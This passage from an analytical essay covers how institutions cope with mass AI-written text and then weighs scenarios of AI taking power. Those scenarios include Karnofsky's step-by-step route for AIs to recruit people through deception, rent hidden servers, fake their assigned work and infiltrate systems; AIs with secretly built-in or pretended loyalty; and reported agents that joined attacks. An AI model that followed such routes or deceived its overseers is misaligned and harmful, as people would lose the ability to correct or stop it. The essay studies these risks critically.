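The effort of writing used to give some protection to institutions that accept text from the public. AI has removed much of that protection, and scientists noticed early. arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls this a stopgap. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

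The 4% rise doesn't prove that the cap failed, because October is usually a busy month and submissions might otherwise have grown faster. But a cap on each submitter doesn't limit growth from more people submitting one or two papers each, and a research group can split its submissions among its members. The cap also doesn't restore the need for a person to understand a paper before it is posted. An earlier rule did more to ensure that people read papers first. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, which means other experts should have read them.

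STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for its 2027 meeting. It limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the organisers want to discourage people from submitting results they don't understand. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two meetings.

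The video requires a person, at least until AI can produce a convincing video of a named author. But an author can read out a script that a model wrote, and nobody can ask questions of a recording. Publishing the names may be the stronger measure, because colleagues will remember who submitted five bad papers. Lance Fortnow writes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that some theorists want hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own work. An interviewer can ask unexpected questions, but only a few candidates get an interview, whereas a conference has to deal with everyone who submits.

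### Public comments

American agencies must usually publish proposed rules and consider the comments they receive. Almost anyone may comment, and people were submitting fake comments in bulk before chatbots existed. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names.

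In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told officials what he had done and asked them to remove the comments.

The law treats a public comment as an argument rather than a vote, so a thousand versions of one point should count no more than one. Officials who follow that rule only need to group similar comments, which software does well. Elected or appointed boards may still respond to the number of comments. In 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas heaters, many of them through a service that uses AI to help write them. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said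 they had not written anything. The board rejected the limits, but nobody can show that the comments changed its decision, since the gas industry was also lobbying in person.

An agency could require proof of identity from everyone who comments. This would stop comments from invented people, but it would also deter tenants or employees who fear retaliation, and a real person could still sign whatever a model wrote. Telephoning a sample of senders costs less and still lets anyone comment. It also adds a human check, but the agency learns only whether the sender agreed to the comment.

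### Filings and court orders

Courts already had a rule that applies to AI errors in legal filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023 a New York judge, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Some judges then required lawyers to declare whether they had used AI or to certify that a person had checked its output. A federal appeals court in New Orleans considered such a rule but dropped it in 2024.

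Fines have not stopped people from submitting invented material to courts. By the spring of 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than a thousand such cases, many from people without a lawyer. Some judges have moved to heavier penalties. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case, writing that fines were not proving effective.

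A certificate is just one more sentence, which a model can also write. Its value depends on the threat of punishment for a false one, and on someone looking up the cited cases. The opposing lawyer or a judge's clerk usually has to do that checking, and can need hours to refute a brief that an AI produced in minutes. The threat is strongest for lawyers, who can lose their licences, and much weaker for people who represent themselves and have no professional reputation to protect.

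Judges' offices have made the same mistake, with greater effect because a court order has legal force. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked part of a state law with an order that named people who were not in the case and misquoted the law. He replaced the order after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors. In October he told the Senate that a clerk had used an AI tool to draft it and that it had not gone through the usual review. His office now has a second clerk check every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

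## Risk scenarios: could an AI that acts only through text take power?

Judge Wingate could replace a faulty order and change how his office worked because he was still in charge of it. AI safety researchers worry most about scenarios in which people lose that ability. In this sense, an AI would have taken power if it or the people directing it could decide what happens to everyone else and nobody could reverse those decisions. This has never happened, so we can only judge the scenarios by their assumptions and by how well their steps fit what agents and institutions have already done.

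### Karnofsky's case that AIs without bodies could win

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known argument that an AI acting only through text could take power in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AIs would want to do this. He assumes that AIs around the world cooperate against people, but not that they are more intelligent than people.

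1. A company trains an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Running the AI costs far less than training it, so the company can run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money, for example by trading or by developing new technology, and the money pays for more computers and more copies.
4. Some copies recruit people through promises, deception or threats, and these people rent servers and buy property in their own names.
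5. The AIs now have computers that the authorities can't easily find or switch off. They might also stay on the company's servers and fake the work they are supposed to be doing.
6. From there they infiltrate other computer systems and acquire enough weapons and robots to overpower human armies.

Karnofsky bases the number of copies on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimates that training the first such AI takes as much computing as running several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies would be a workforce equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, use a different method. They expect the largest AI company to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second, and they assume that each copy needs as many as a human brain, which estimates put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. That would be enough to run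 between one million and ten billion copies, a range that includes Cotra's estimate.

Working at a large scale helps an agent most with tasks it can easily retry, such as sending phishing emails, and much less when it needs one particular login or a building permit.

Agents have already spent money, hired shop staff and broken into other companies' servers, so the middle steps of the argument are no longer purely speculative. But a company signed the lease for the shop, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. No agent has taken anything like the last step, which would also require much more than text. Karnofsky is in effect claiming that AIs could use text to obtain the machines and helpers they lack.

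The most doubtful assumption is that the AIs would cooperate. Many companies and governments will have their own AIs, which might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs side with one another. That is true, but AIs from rival developers might want different things, and some might report the others. Even among the 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026, only about 700 joined the attack. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people would act on them in time, because revolutions can start quickly once people see a chance of winning.

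### The comparison with a dictator

*Memetic Judo #2* is an online guide to answering people who think an AI without a body is harmless. It credits Karl von Wendt with the reply that dictators plainly change the world, even though a dictator could not invade another country alone either.

Dictators rule by giving instructions, and their own physical strength hardly matters, which is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need a body to take power. But comparing an AI to a dictator assumes that the AI already has whatever makes people obey a dictator. Soldiers know who the dictator is, and some are loyal or owe him their careers. Others obey out of fear, which works only while each officer expects the others to punish disobedience. A stranger who emailed the officers the same order would have none of these advantages, and Barnard argued that an order nobody accepts has no authority.

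Even autocrats can't take obedience for granted. Davidson and colleagues cite research on how autocrats depend on groups such as the army, and on how often soldiers refuse to help with coups.

An AI could gain some of a dictator's advantages. If it wrote from a minister's account, recipients would be more likely to comply because they would think the minister had written, until someone telephoned the minister. It could also pay or blackmail people, but a bribed official usually sells one favour, and a blackmailed one has a strong reason to go to the police if the demands grow. The example of dictators shows that someone can rule through instructions, but not that an unknown sender could reach that position. Most dictators reached it with the help of people who knew them.

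### Lee's objection: permits, factories and suspicious recruits

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Karnofsky's AIs would fail because they would need physical resources and human cooperation. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. It would need factories to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the AI built its factories on a deserted island, it would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

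A comment in Understanding AI, apparently by Lee, adds that people are easiest to persuade face to face, harder by telephone and hardest by text, and that an AI starts with no friends. The persuasion experiments weaken this point, since Claude steered people's quiz answers by typed chat more often than paid human persuaders did. But the experiments did not test whether people could be persuaded to risk prison for a stranger.

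One of Lee's readers replied that a person can already earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. *Memetic Judo #2* lists several kinds of people who might help an AI, including people who don't know they are working for one, people who believe it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm. Those who don't know are probably the easiest to recruit, because contractors rarely ask who is behind a purchase order. But they will stay unaware only while the work looks ordinary. A builder might put up a warehouse for an AI without suspecting anything, but would probably ask questions about a missile plant.

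Lee's objection is strong against an AI that tries to build an army in secret. Some of the fraudsters described earlier went undetected for years, but they were moving money, which doesn't require buildings that people would notice. The objection is much weaker if people have already put AI in control of factories and weapons. Lee himself finds it plausible that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us, so he proposes keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. He and Karnofsky disagree mainly about how much control people will give AI. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put it in charge of weapons and infrastructure because doing so will be profitable or useful.

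### Who would keep the power stations running?

An AI also needs electricity, chips and repairs, all of which now depend on people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the point at which a population of AIs could survive and grow without human help. In her debate with Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she gives this a better than even chance of happening within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

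Cotra thinks that software holds robots back more than hardware does, and notes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Lee answers that robot hands are far worse than human ones and that a robot that breaks down every week isn't worth buying. He has also seen working machines spread slowly. Six years after he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, they still weren't. He expects that reaching 100 million or more humanoid robots will take 10 to 20 years once a good prototype exists.

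That range is reasonable even with very fast growth. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, their total output would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on faster growth, fewer robots or a different technology. As an example of the last, she thinks a very intelligent AI might develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological.

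They also disagree about skills that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even if they still had all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on those skills, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

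She guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. This number matters more than the date when AIs could do without people entirely, because a few thousand people would be far easier to coerce or recruit. The remaining workers might not need much expertise if an AI could direct them through earpieces. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would not put up with it.

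The need for robots is a strong objection to the idea that a text-only AI could exterminate humanity and survive, but a weaker objection to the idea that it could rule, because a ruler can leave the miners and electricians it needs in their jobs. Most of these workers would keep the power on anyway, because their own homes and hospitals depend on it. They could still cut off particular data centres, and Karnofsky concedes that concentrated servers would be vulnerable. But they would have to know which ones to target and agree to act before the AI spread elsewhere.

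### Gradual disempowerment

Lee's remedy works only if people keep AI out of positions of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may give up those positions one at a time, without any AI plotting to take them.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions most obviously through elections and consumer choice, but governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would keep their votes but lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

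Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways AI could change a government. If the government collected most of its taxes from AI companies, it would lose less by neglecting schools or restricting political rights. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. If it automated the police and the army, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. Politicians might still pass the laws, but ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says.

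Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists that humans make its decisions may lose to a faster rival, and a country may fear the same. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but the government would have economic power over them.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares humanity's position with that of kings who became figureheads. A British bill still needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Officials could likewise keep signing every order long after they had stopped deciding what was in them.

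The argument assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, that those who hold back from using it will lose out to competitors, and that being needed has protected people at least as much as laws have. The last assumption is the hardest to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, we have never seen a society that doesn't need human labour. Oil states are only a partial test. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, presumably because its institutions were already strong, so a change in a state's source of revenue doesn't by itself determine whether it stays democratic.

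Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios assume technology drives society, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance and open conflict that people would probably organise. Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it.

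This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts by governments and cultures to push back, and explain why they might fail. But they give little reason to think such attempts would usually fail. Recent evidence is mixed. Courts and conferences added human checks when AI-written text caused trouble, while Anthropic replaced most human approvals of individual commands in Claude Code with software. Resistance could also backfire, since a government that fears strikes has one more reason to automate.

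Gradual disempowerment requires less of a text-only agent than Karnofsky's scenario does, because tax administration, legal drafting and policy advice are all office work, and no agent has to hide a factory. Automating the police and the army would still require physical machines.

### AI-enabled coups

In the coup scenarios, a person takes power with AI's help. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators have had to share some power, because they needed soldiers, civil servants and workers who might refuse orders. AI could remove that limit by replacing those people.

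One of their examples of refusal comes from October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. The refusals didn't save Cox's job, but the public learned from them that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned the following August. An AI trained to obey the president could have dismissed Cox without any resignations to alert the public.

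Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. First, a leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. In one scenario, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Second, someone could secretly build a loyalty into a system. This would most likely be the head of an AI company, with the company's AI workforce doing the technical work. Copies of that system, and later systems it helped to build, could carry the loyalty into government. Third, a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

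The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues say this goes far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they were writing. The first two dangers also require governments or armies to have deployed such systems. The argument doesn't depend on a single company leading in AI or on the country being an autocracy.

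Lee's objection about factories and permits is weaker here because a head of state already has an army and doesn't need to build one in secret. A small part of that army may be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition also applies poorly here, because the coup scenarios include resignations and public outcry, and Davidson and colleagues ask whether strikes would still work if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

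They raise some of the better objections themselves: armies will be cautious, the public will want government AI to follow the law, and testers may learn to detect hidden loyalties. They answer that a war or an emergency could rush these decisions, and that testers may have weaker AI than the company they are checking. They also concede that a plotter might rely on an AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power itself.

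Replacing officials with AI could even make a coup harder. Human officials differ in what they will agree to, so a president can keep dismissing them until one agrees, as Nixon did. An AI trained to refuse illegal orders might refuse every time, though the president could feed it false information or have someone retrain it. The result depends on who controls the training and who can inspect it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a loyalty hidden in one system would not be present in all of them.

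An agent limited to text could replace the officials who draft dismissals, approve surveillance or stop payments, but it couldn't replace soldiers. It would be most useful to an elected leader who was dismantling checks on their power over several years. The police and the army would still be human, and they might go along with each step because the paperwork looked normal. Robodebt shows how far an unlawful policy can get through routine administration, even when nobody is plotting to take power.

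### Seizing authority, borrowing it and shaping decisions

These scenarios differ in how an agent gains influence over an institution's actions, which affects how people can stop it. The water company's payments are a small example.

| How the agent gains influence | What it does at the water company | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It seizes authority | Steals the treasurer's login and sends a payment order | Someone notices and cancels the login |
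| Its owner lends it authority | Uses a login the company gave it | The company takes the login back |
| It shapes what officials read | Writes the summary on which the treasurer relies | The treasurer checks another source |

Karnofsky's scenario relies heavily on the agent seizing authority. This is the most alarming method but a fragile one, because the agent has to stay hidden and people who discover it have an obvious reason to act together. Stolen access can still do lasting damage in the meantime, as the Binance theft did.

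Authority is harder to challenge when someone has lent it to the agent. The bank has good reason to honour the agent's order, and employees assume that someone approved the arrangement. The company can withdraw the agent's login, but only if it still has people who can do the agent's work. A useful test is whether it could switch the agent off and still pay its suppliers the next day. In a coup scenario, the head of state may have lent the authority, and then only a court, a legislature or officials who refuse to obey could take it back.

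An agent that shapes what officials read may not need the power to approve anything. The treasurer still makes the decision and signs the order, so the records show a human decision and nobody has broken an access rule. In gradual disempowerment, much of the influence would be of this kind, along with authority that owners willingly lend. Such influence can also help an agent gain direct access. If the agent writes the reports on its own performance, it can affect whether the company gives it the treasurer's login next year. The company can reduce that risk by having someone else write those reports from the bank's records.
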